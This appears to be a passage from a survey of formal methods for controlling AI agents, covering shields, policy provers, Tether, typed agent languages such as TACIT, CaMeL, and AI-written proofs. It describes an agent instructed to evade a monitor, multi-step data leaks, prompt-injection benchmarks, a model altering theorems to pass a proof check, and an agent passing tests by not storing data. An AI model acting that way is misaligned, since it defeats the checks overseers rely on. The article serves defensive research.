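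Suppose a robot works in a corridor with a charger at one end. On each turn it moves one square out, moves one square back or waits, and each of these uses one unit of battery. The battery holds ten units, and the robot refills it on reaching the charger. The rule is that the battery must never be empty anywhere else:

```
always not (battery = 0 and distance > 0)
```

The algorithm first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state from which all the robot's actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. For example, a robot with one unit of charge left, two squares from the charger, has not broken the rule yet but will do so next turn whatever it does, so the algorithm marks that state. On the next pass, it marks the state with two units left at three squares. The process ends because the model has finitely many states, and the marked states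 are then exactly those in which the robot has fewer units of charge than squares to the charger.

The shield blocks any action that leads to a marked state. When the robot is two squares out with three units left, it may wait or go back but not go further. If the floor is slippery and a move might use two units, the algorithm has to plan for the worse outcome. This reduces the robot's maximum distance from five squares to three, even if it never slips.

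In the 2017 experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases they learned better. The main drawback is that someone must supply a model of which actions are unsafe and when. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relax this requirement by allowing a range for each probability in the model, such as a 1% to 3% chance of slipping. The agent must satisfy the rule with a required probability even under the worst values in those ranges. They prove that their shield admits every strategy that is safe under the model and no unsafe one. The ranges can be estimated from sampled experience, with a small chance that they are wrong.

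Nobody has a finite model of an office or the internet, so this method does not carry over directly to agents based on language models. But some useful rules, such as "verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund", can be checked using only a record of past actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates such rules into logic and enforces them while the model is generating its next action. Agents using Agent-C completed at least as many tasks as they did under other safeguards. This result is more informative than their 100% compliance with the rules, which any working checker should achieve. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) adds explicit assumptions about the environment to such rules, making it easier to see what a guarantee depends on.

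### Proving that a new policy permits nothing extra

Policies change as agents take on new work, and each change might permit something nobody intended. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents, has a supervisor outside the agent's workload that checks outgoing requests. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor can let an agent read data from a service while blocking it from writing to the same service. Operators can change the network rules while the agent is running. People can easily miss how rules interact, for example when a read-only folder contains another folder that a separate rule makes writable.

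*What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces OpenShell's policy prover. It translates a policy into logical formulas and gives them to Z3, a solver that either finds values that make a formula true or proves none exist. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had already applied this kind of reasoning to its cloud. AWS uses it to work out who can access a customer's resources and whether stored data is open to the internet, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026).

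A containment query asks whether everything a new policy permits was already permitted under the old one. Suppose each request *r* has a host, a method (GET reads data, DELETE removes it) and a path. An operator wants to replace the old policy below with the new one, which looks narrower:

```
old(r):  host = files and method = GET and path starts with /team/

new(r):  (host = files and method = GET and path starts with /team/reports/)
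         or
         (host = files and path = /team/status)
```

The solver looks for a request that satisfies new(*r*) but not old(*r*). It finds none under the first line of the new policy, because any path that starts with `/team/reports/` also starts with `/team/`, and the other two conditions are the same. The second line meets the old policy's conditions on host and path but doesn't restrict the method, so the solver returns a counterexample, a DELETE request for `/team/status`. If the operator adds "method = GET" to that line, the solver proves that no counterexample exists. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many possible paths.

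The query is decidable only if the policy language is simple enough. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable comparison as one reason OpenShell is adopting Cedar, AWS's policy language. Cedar's designers, like those of the restricted programming languages described earlier, gave up some expressiveness for decidability, for example by leaving out loops.

A containment proof compares two policies but doesn't show that either is safe. If the old policy permitted a leak, a new policy that permits the same leak will pass. The proof also assumes that the supervisor and the server receiving the request both interpret it the way the formulas represent it.

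Such proofs matter more now that AI systems write policies themselves. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an AI agent may write a policy that passes the existing tests but fails on other inputs. It offers a Z3-based tool to prove policies correct. Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview in December 2026, uses a language model to draft rules from a company's documents and automated reasoning to find conflicts between the rules. People then approve the rules, and software outside the agent enforces them on every tool call. The agent can use only the tools and network destinations that the company has explicitly allowed.

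### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Rules that check each request separately cannot stop a leak that takes several steps. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to read a confidential inventory and to upload a status report to an outside website. The agent uploads the report, overwrites the report file with the inventory, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but a checker should allow only the first.

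Tether, a system from Google DeepMind, handles this by labeling each file, for example as "public" or "sensitive". A copy takes the label of the original, so the report becomes sensitive when the agent copies the inventory over it. The rule against uploading sensitive files then blocks the second upload. The label carries over even if the agent first copies the inventory through a chain of temporary files. Tether also labels the agent's working memory, so if the agent reads a sensitive file, Tether treats whatever the agent writes afterwards as sensitive.

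A command's effects are hard to predict from its text, so Tether first runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system and holds back its network traffic. Tether records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and infers from them a sequence of simpler actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits all of these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

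The proof assistant Lean has verified the part that applies the policy to these inferred actions. It checked, for example, that adding a permissive rule can never cancel another rule's denial. It also checked that seven properties of the 24-rule policy from the team's experiments hold for action sequences of any length. One is that if the agent starts without secret data, no data labelled secret ever enters its working memory.

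Nobody has proved that Tether infers the right actions from system calls. If it misses a copy, the label will be wrong and the policy may permit a leak. Sistla and colleagues tested the inference with randomly generated file operations and with an AI agent that they instructed to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third version, after the team fixed the gaps. The trusted base also includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing software and the network proxy.

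The team then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, using only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. The table compares Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% of 344 | 4.7% of 1,590 |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
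| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

System calls don't show whether an agent used what it read, so Tether assumes, to be safe, that it did. This causes some of its false alarms. In 17 of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, the agent had read secret or sensitive files, for instance by searching the whole disk for a word.

Among the other runs the team could replay, 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can make. A further 36.3% and 71.5% involved background processes or databases, which Tether can block but not yet follow in detail. The team also refined the policy on benchmark traces, so it may make more mistakes on new tasks. Writing a good policy can take a long time. Sistla and colleagues mention that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years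 of work.

### Harm that the policy permits

A checker can stop a harm that builds up over many steps only if it tracks the right quantity. Tether's labels would not stop the hundred payments of $900 described earlier, because no secret data leaves the machine. A limit on the running total would stop them, and Sistla and colleagues suggest adding counts and rate limits. But a separate total for each agent would miss payments that several agents split between them, so someone has to anticipate how the harm might build up.

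A monitor is also limited to preventing actions. It can stop an agent from deleting a database that has no backup, but it cannot guarantee that the agent will ever back up the database.

Moon and Varshney point out that the guarantee weakens as the permitted actions become broader. If one permitted action is "run this shell command", a proof that the agent takes only permitted actions rules out very little, because a shell command can do almost anything on the machine. Tether recovers part of the guarantee by checking the command's effects, which is possible because programs normally reach files and networks through the operating system. No comparable interface exists for checking the effects of "send this text to a person". A policy can limit who receives messages and how many, but a permitted message might still persuade someone to transfer money, and the checker has no control over what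 that person does.

The checker also has no access to the agent's reasons. A policy that lets an agent edit a file may allow it either to fix a bug or to deliberately insert one. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee because judging these requires interpreting the AI's output. A policy can protect an agent's shutdown software, whatever the agent's goals, by denying the agent any access to it. This does not show that the agent would leave the software alone if it found a way around the policy.

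## Making agents act through programs in a typed language

Tether can only determine what a command does by running it. If an agent instead writes its actions as a program in a suitable language, a compiler can detect a leak and reject the program before it runs.

Many agents call tools one at a time. Others write a short program that calls several tools, with loops and conditions between the calls. A compiler can then examine the whole program before it runs.

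Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, give a small example in the language Scala. A program asks a model for code that subtracts 50 from an account balance and returns the new balance as a whole number. The model writes:

```
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The last line returns text instead of a number. In a language that finds type errors only while a program is running, the subtraction would already have happened by the time the error appeared, and a retry might subtract another 50. Scala's compiler checks both lines before either runs, so the balance stays at 100. The model then receives the error message and tries again.

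To control what an agent may do, types have to describe permissions as well as the shape of data.

### Access capabilities and pure functions

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system in which an agent acts by sending Scala 3 programs to a server, which runs only those that compile. Like the proof for PocketFlow, TACIT's guarantee is meant to hold even if an attacker controls the model.

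An access capability is a program value that grants permission to use a resource. In TACIT, a `FileSystem` value lets a program open files in one folder, and a `Network` value lets it contact a fixed set of hosts. Programs cannot create these values and must obtain them from TACIT's library.

An experimental feature of Scala 3, capture checking, records access capabilities in types. Suppose `f` is a file that a program may write to. A function that writes a piece of text to `f` has this type:

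```
String ->{f} Unit
```

The function takes text (`String`), returns nothing of interest (`Unit`), and may use `f`. The braces contain the function's capture set, which lists every access capability the function might use. The compiler works out this set from the function's code. The set may include capabilities the function doesn't use, but it never omits one that it does, so a function that writes to `f` only under certain conditions still has `f` in its capture set.

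A function with an empty capture set is called pure. It can compute a result from its input, but it cannot write to a file, contact a server or change anything else outside itself. Its type has a plain arrow, as in `String -> String`.

TACIT uses pure functions to protect secrets. When a program reads a file from a folder that the user has marked as secret, the library returns the text inside a wrapper named `Classified`. The agent's program has no way to take the text out. It can only process the text where it is, using `map`:

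```
def map[B](op: T -> B): Classified[B]
```

Here `T` is the type of the wrapped data and `B` is the type of the result. `map` applies the function `op` to the data and wraps the result. The plain arrow means `op` must be pure.

### Summarising a secret contract

The following program, adapted from an example by Odersky and colleagues, summarises a contract that the agent's own model must not see:

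```
val summary = requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
  val doc = readClassified("/contracts/lease.txt")
  chat("Summarise this contract.", doc)
}
println(summary)
```

`requestFileSystem` gives the code inside the braces an access capability for one folder. `readClassified` returns the contract in its wrapper. `chat` passes the contract to a separate language model that the user trusts, such as one running on the user's computer, and returns the summary, also in a wrapper. `println` prints the summary on the user's screen but sends the agent's model only the text `Classified(****)`. The program compiles because the contract and its summary stay wrapped.

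Now suppose the agent tries to post the summary to a website:

```
requestNetwork(Set("example.com")) {
  summary.map(text => httpPost("https://example.com", text))
}
```

`httpPost` needs a `Network` access capability, which the surrounding block supplies. If we call that capability `net`, the function inside `map` has the type `String ->{net} String`. But `map` requires a function of type `String -> String`, which has an empty capture set. The compiler reports the mismatch, and the server runs none of the program. A sandbox might well have allowed this leak, since the agent is allowed to read the contract and to use the network.

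Simpler attempts also fail. `httpPost(url, summary)` does not compile, because `httpPost` accepts text and `summary` is a wrapper. Converting the wrapper to text gives only `Classified(****)`. Requesting network access inside the function doesn't help, because the request needs an access capability, so the function would still not be pure. A program also cannot keep a file handle after the block that granted it has ended, because the handle's type would refer to an access capability that exists only inside the block, and the compiler rejects any result with such a type.

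These rules aim at a property called noninterference. If two runs of a program differ only in their secret data, everything an outsider can observe must be the same in both. For a program *P*, public input *x* and any two secrets *s* and *s′*:

```
public output of P(x, s) = public output of P(x, s′)
```

This also rules out leaks in which no secret text leaves the machine. If an agent emails a lawyer only when a contract contains a penalty clause, anyone who sees the email learns something about the contract. In TACIT, a test for such a clause returns a wrapped true-or-false value, and Scala's `if` accepts only an unwrapped one, so the agent's program does not compile.

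Noninterference is defined by comparing two runs with different secrets. Tether monitors only one run, so it has to treat every secret an agent has read as one the agent used. TACIT can let a program process a secret contract and then post a public notice, because the compiler can establish that the contract has no influence on the notice.

Like other type systems, capture checking rejects some harmless programs. In one of the experiments, an agent wrote a function to print the first five lines of each file in a folder. The compiler rejected the program because the agent declared the function's input as `FileEntry`, the type of a file handle that holds no access capabilities, and every real handle holds one. Writing `FileEntry^`, which allows access capabilities, would have fixed that error.

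### What has to be trusted and what is banned

TACIT's trusted base has four parts: the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled programs, TACIT's library of access capabilities, and the model that processes the secrets. The reusable part of the library is about 1,000 lines long. The trusted model must not retain a secret and output it in answer to a later request. The compiler cannot check this, so whoever sets up the model has to ensure it.

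Researchers have already produced machine-checked soundness proofs for the core of capture checking. According to Odersky and colleagues, a further proof would be needed to show that the restricted version of Scala for agents delivers the promised guarantees. This version, called safe mode, bans several features that would let a program hide an access capability from the compiler:

- Unchecked type casts and pattern matches, which could relabel a function that uses the network as pure.
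- Annotations that switch off some of the compiler's checks.
- A library module that deliberately bypasses capture checking.
- Reflection, which lets a program find and call code by name while it is running, when the compiler can no longer check it.
- Global objects and functions that are not themselves safe.

Safe mode still allows exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, because ordinary events such as dividing by zero or running out of memory can cause them. An error message might contain a secret, so TACIT catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which can stay inside a wrapper. Library authors can also exempt code from safe mode by marking it as safe, but they then have to justify the exemption themselves, and the code becomes part of the trusted base.

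### What TACIT's experiments measured

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project that contained a folder of secrets. For each model, they ran 131 trials with the wrappers on and another 131 with the secrets supplied as plain text. In 120 of each 131 trials, the agent had an ordinary task, and planted text was meant to make it leak secrets. In the other 11, the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext.

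| Model | Trials without a leak, wrappers on | Trials without a leak, wrappers off | Ordinary tasks completed, wrappers on | Ordinary tasks completed, wrappers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

As with Agent-C, the perfect scores mainly show that the implementation has no obvious gap. Without wrappers, secrets leaked in two of Claude's trials and eleven of MiniMax's, and ten of these thirteen leaks came from users' own requests. Claude also had a lower completion rate without wrappers, but Odersky and colleagues suggest that it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that types helped it.

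They also measured whether writing Scala makes agents worse at their work. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, they compared ordinary tool calls with TACIT for three models in two domains, running each task ten times. TACIT raised the scores by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. They suggest that clearly typed data and the compiler's error messages helped the models. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, or five issues.

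In the customer-service tests, the tools returned customer records as ordinary data instead of wrapping them. The results therefore show how writing typed programs affects performance, but not how hiding data from the model that writes them would affect it.

Having to write typed programs lowers task success more for some models than for others. In LACUNA, a later system from the same group, a model can leave gaps in its program and fill them with more code while the program runs, and the compiler checks each addition. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as "on par", but a drop of 14 points is substantial. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% without it. In one domain, the compiler rejected 89% of its programs. A model that writes poor Scala remains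 safe under this approach but completes few tasks.

### Tracking data while the program runs

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, controls the flow of data at run time instead. It divides the agent's work between two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). A planner receives the user's request but no outside data, and writes a program in Python. A quarantined model reads outside data, such as emails and web pages, but has no access to tools.

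Suppose a user asks the agent to email a summary of some meeting notes to a colleague. The planner writes a program that finds the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the summary. The planner has finished before the program opens the notes, so nothing in the notes can add a step to the plan, though they could still distort the summary. CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. For example, the policy can block an email that contains private data if the recipient isn't allowed to read it.

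Because CaMeL makes these checks while a program runs, it may stop the program after some of its actions have taken effect. According to Odersky and colleagues, CaMeL limits the planner to a subset of Python in which programs cannot define their own functions. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically carry over to a system in which protected agents call one another.

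AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether agents can complete everyday tasks when some of the data they read has been tampered with. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on it and compared the results with CaMeL's published figures for the same models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Domain | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
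| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack messaging | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Each system let through one attack in about 1,900 trials. TACIT's failure came from the benchmark's scoring, which counted a permitted quotation from public hotel reviews as a successful attack. With o4-mini, TACIT's completion rate was 28 points lower than the other system's on office work and 21 points lower on Slack, though Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' completion rates comparable. In these domains, TACIT wraps the emails, files and messages that the agent has to work with. This may explain part of the gap, but the experiment did not test it.

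In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) measured the drawbacks of enforcement more directly. Their system, ELBA, has agents write programs in Haskell, a language whose types show which outside effects a program may have. ELBA can also label data with who may see it and which sources influenced it. When an agent reads from an untrusted source, its permissions drop to the level of that source. The compiler enforces part of these restrictions, and a library checks the labels at run time. Unlike CaMeL's planner, an ELBA agent can read data and then decide what to do next, but with fewer permissions if the data is untrusted.

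Zhou and colleagues found that four newer models resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's standard Slack attacks even without a policy, so these attacks are no longer a very informative test of a defence. They therefore simulated a worst case in which an attacker had already taken control of the part of the agent that read the data. They ran 735 trials per model with the policy and 735 without it. No attack succeeded with the policy, while 16% to 42% succeeded without it. But the policy also blocked some legitimate actions, which reduced task completion from 67%–76% to 40%–48%, a drop of 23 to 33 percentage points depending on the model.

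### Typing the order of actions

Capture sets describe which resources a program may use, but not in what order. Some rules depend on order, such as a rule that an agent must request approval before changing a code repository. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a language whose compiler checks such rules. Each function's type lists the outside operations it may perform, and the compiler also summarizes the orders in which the function may request them.

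In the paper's main example, a function asks a person to approve a change and makes the change if the answer is yes. We can write *a* for the approval request and *w* for the request to write to the repository. The possible sequences are then *a*, if the person declines, and *aw*. The developer states the rule as follows:

```
Approval.request >> Repo.apply
```

This permits any sequence in which no *w* comes before the first *a*. Both possible sequences comply, so the compiler has proved that the function obeys the rule. If every possible sequence broke the rule, the compiler would reject the function. If only some broke it, the compiler would let the program run with a monitor that blocks any request that would break the rule.

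The comparison is always decidable because the compiler uses a simplified summary of the program's behaviour instead of analysing its exact behaviour. The summary may include sequences that never occur. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory, can recognise the sequences in the summary, and another can recognise those the rule permits. An algorithm can always determine whether one such set contains the other.

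ETAS applies the same rule when the agent runs in preview mode, where a stand-in replaces the real write operation. The requested write still counts even though it changes nothing, so a developer can find a missing approval before the agent touches a real repository.

The rule in the example requires an approval request but not a positive answer, and after one request it permits any number of writes. An ordinary `if` statement in the program checks the answer, and trusted software outside the agent has to check that the person approved this particular change.

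Tan and colleagues prove that programs in a simplified core of ETAS always obey their rules, provided every outside action passes through ETAS's checks. In their small safety tests, a coding agent behaved as expected in ten scripted scenarios, and the compiler accepted two correct test programs and rejected four faulty ones. They did not measure whether the rules cause agents to complete fewer tasks.

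### Why a typed agent can still mislead

Odersky and colleagues list three things that TACIT does not prevent, including leaks through timing and harm by external commands. A pure function could take longer to run if a secret has some feature, and an agent that measured the delay would learn whether the secret has it. Once a Scala program starts another program, such as a version-control tool, Scala's rules no longer apply to what that tool does. TACIT can limit which commands an agent may start, and the researchers recommend a sandbox as well.

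The remaining limit is that a program can comply with every type and still produce a wrong result. Consider this program, which changes the contract before anyone summarises it:

```
doc.map(text => text.replace("not ", ""))
```

The program compiles because the function is pure and the result stays wrapped. But the function has changed "the tenant may not sublet" to "the tenant may sublet", so the user will receive a false summary. The compiler can't detect the change because the original and altered contracts have the same type, `Classified[String]`. Noninterference doesn't prevent the change either, since it restricts who can learn about the contract, not whether what they learn is true.

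Like the action policies described earlier, types cannot stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. Zhao and colleagues stress that the protection is only as tight as the permissions a developer grants. In their AgentDojo tests, eight attacks in about 1,900 trials succeeded against LACUNA, a result they consider consistent with this limit.

More detailed types can rule out some false results. Zhou and colleagues built an agent that compiles bibliographies from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. Their library gives DBLP records the type `Trusted Bib`, and the agent's program cannot create values of that type itself. The function that adds entries to the bibliography accepts only this type, so the agent cannot invent a publication. But it could still mislead the user by leaving out every paper that contradicts a particular conclusion, because the type guarantees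 where each entry came from, not that the selection is fair.

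## Requiring outputs that a program can check

For some kinds of work, a program can check the result instead of the actions that produced it. A Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute, regardless of who filled it in or how. An AI system that nobody trusts or understands can therefore do useful work if a small trusted program checks each answer and discards those that fail.

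Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but nobody has to read them because Lean checks every line. A mathematician only has to confirm that the final statement, with the definitions it uses, matches Fermat's claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2.

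### Code that arrives with a proof

George Necula applied the same idea to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). A host computer publishes a safety policy, for instance that programs may read only their own memory. A stranger sends the host a program, along with a proof that it obeys the policy. The host uses the program's instructions to derive a logical formula that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the policy. It runs the program only if the proof establishes that formula. Such a proof is a certificate, meaning evidence that a small independent program can check.

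The eBPF verifier receives no such help and has to find its own argument that a program is safe. This is why it rejected the harmless loop that scans a whole network packet:

```
i = 0
while i < length:
    read packet[i]
    i = i + 1
```

With proof-carrying code, the author could attach a short argument that covers every pass. The counter *i* starts at 0 and only increases, so it is never negative. The loop's condition ensures that *i* is less than *length* at each read, so every read falls inside the packet. The loop must end because *length* − *i* falls by one on each pass. The host only has to check these steps, however long the packet is.

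An attacker gains nothing by tampering with the program on its way to the host. If someone changes `<` to `<=`, the last pass reads one place beyond the end of the packet. The host's formula changes with the program, so the old proof doesn't establish the new formula, and no valid proof of it exists.

An AI model can take the stranger's place. Suppose an engineer wants a function that sorts lists of whole numbers. The work might go like this:

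1. The engineer writes the specification as a theorem in Lean, leaving the function and the proof blank:

```
theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

It states that, for every list `xs`, no item in `sort xs` is larger than any item after it.

2. The model writes the function `sort` and a proof of the theorem.

3. Lean's kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs, goes through every step. If one is invalid, the model receives an error message and tries again.

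4. Another program confirms that the model has proved the engineer's theorem and not an easier one, and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own.

5. The engineer's software compiles and runs the function that the theorem is about.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof writing one of the best uses of language models, since a checker rejects any nonsense they produce. The fourth step is necessary because a model under pressure to succeed might alter the theorem or assume what it has to prove. Axiom, a company that used AI agents to verify cryptographic circuits, runs such a check on its agents' theorems to guard against this.

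Checking a given proof is a routine computation, so Rice's theorem does not prevent it. Like a type checker, the checker is sound but not complete, because it rejects any program that comes without a valid proof, including correct programs whose proofs the model failed to find.

### Grammar, types and full specifications

Developers can require something weaker than a proof. The table shows three such requirements for the sorting function, each with an answer that fails the check and a wrong answer that passes it. The answers are in Python-like code, and `xs` is the input list.

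| Requirement | Fails the check | Passes but is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The code follows the language's grammar | `return sorted(xs` | `return "done"` |
| The function also returns a list of whole numbers | `return "done"` | `return xs` |
| A proof also shows that the result is in order | `return xs` | `return []` |

A developer can enforce a grammar while the model is writing, using a method called constrained decoding. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes how a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and software picks one according to those probabilities. Before the software picks, constrained decoding removes the tokens that could not lead to a valid output. The same method can make a model fill in a fixed form, such as a refund request with a customer number and an amount. A program will always be able to read the form, though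 the amount may still be wrong.

Types are harder to enforce this way because an unfinished line may look wrong and still turn out right. Suppose a model writing TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, has produced this:

```
let n: number = "abc"
```

Ending the line after `"abc"` would be an error, since `"abc"` is text and `n` must be a number. But the model could still add `.length`, which gives the number 3, so the software has to work out whether any continuation would have the right type. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this, first for a small typed language and then for TypeScript. They tested it on writing, translating and repairing code. Across a diverse set of models, compilation errors fell by more than half, and the share of programs that worked correctly rose consistently.

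Constraints can also make answers worse. Suppose a model starts 90% of its answers with token A and 10% with token B, and only 1% of the A answers follow the grammar, while all of the B answers do. If the model wrote freely and a checker discarded the invalid answers, about 92% of the remaining answers would start with B (0.1 out of 0.109). Under constrained decoding, 90% still start with A, because A is a permitted token. After A, the constraint forces the model into continuations to which it had assigned very low probability. Discarding invalid answers avoids this distortion, but would take about nine attempts per valid answer.

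The measured effects depend on the model and the format. Types helped in the experiments by Mündler and colleagues, but the typed agent programs described earlier raised task success for some models and lowered it for others.

For full specifications, the main choice is how much of the proof to automate. In Lean, the author supplies a proof that the kernel checks step by step. Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for Rust, pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), users often still have to add hints, such as a statement that stays true on every pass of a loop. Few programmers have learned to write these, so Dafny's developers proposed a tool in which a language model supplies them. A wrong hint doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the solver has to prove the hint too.

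### The proofs AI systems wrote in 2026

Before AI could write proofs, producing them took a great deal of work. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which Claude wrote in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem strengthened the claim from "does not crash on the inputs we tried" to "does not crash on any input", and Claude tried to prove the stronger claim.

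EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code), on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have established this. The work took a few weeks.

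Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

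The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover programs that load libraries while running or run on faulty hardware. It covers only the parts of a library that the test program uses. In some cases, it applies only to the version that Claude patched, not to the original.

Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the progress, because the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires on every input, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec*, written for the verification company Runtime Verification. An image library could turn every picture upside down and still satisfy Claude's no-crash property. Anthropic and Theorem could obtain hundreds of specifications with little effort because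 programmers had already written the fuzz tests, but those specifications mostly concern crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with the bugs these specifications leave out, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Such bugs rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect.

The xv6 kernel, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, is closer in size to seL4. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq showing that xv6 does not crash and that a few programs run correctly on it. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4, though the xv6 proof also extends to a detailed model of the hardware. The xv6 proof does not show that every program keeps making progress or that one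 program cannot read another's data.

AI systems have also proved properties much closer to what users want. In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. These include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after such a theft. Cryptographers usually prove such properties for a protocol's design, so a coding mistake can still break them. *AlphaProof Code*, a technical report by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), describes the first proofs to connect these properties to the unmodified code of a widely used protocol implementation.

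AlphaProof Code's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs cover a compiled test program for one-to-one conversations, not all of Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

The Signal and library proofs are both about compiled machine code, so the compiler is not part of the trusted base (everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold). If a compiler introduces a mistake, the proof about its output fails. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for verifying compiled programs, and adds that the same method then works for programs written in many languages. Leip's team has verified a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common.

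### Specifications that leave something out

The cheaper proofs become, the more depends on the theorem. The sorting theorem above says nothing about which items the output contains, so a model could submit this:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. The proof consists of one fact from Lean's library, that an empty list is sorted, since it has no two items that could be out of order. Lean correctly accepts the proof, because the theorem is true of this function.

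The engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same elements as the input. The right condition is that the output is a rearrangement of the input, which Lean writes as `(sort xs).Perm xs`. Requiring only that every item in the input appear in the output, and the reverse, would let a function turn [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2]. If the numbers were payments, one of them would be missing. With the rearrangement condition, every list of numbers has exactly one acceptable output, but the function might still find it by trying every possible order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

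A program can pass its checks and still fail at its purpose without anyone intending it. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The new version passed every test. A proof would not have prevented this if its specification had also left out storage. Suppose the specification required only that reading an entry return the last value written to it. A database that kept everything in temporary memory would comply but lose everything in a power cut, so the specification also has to cover what happens after a restart.

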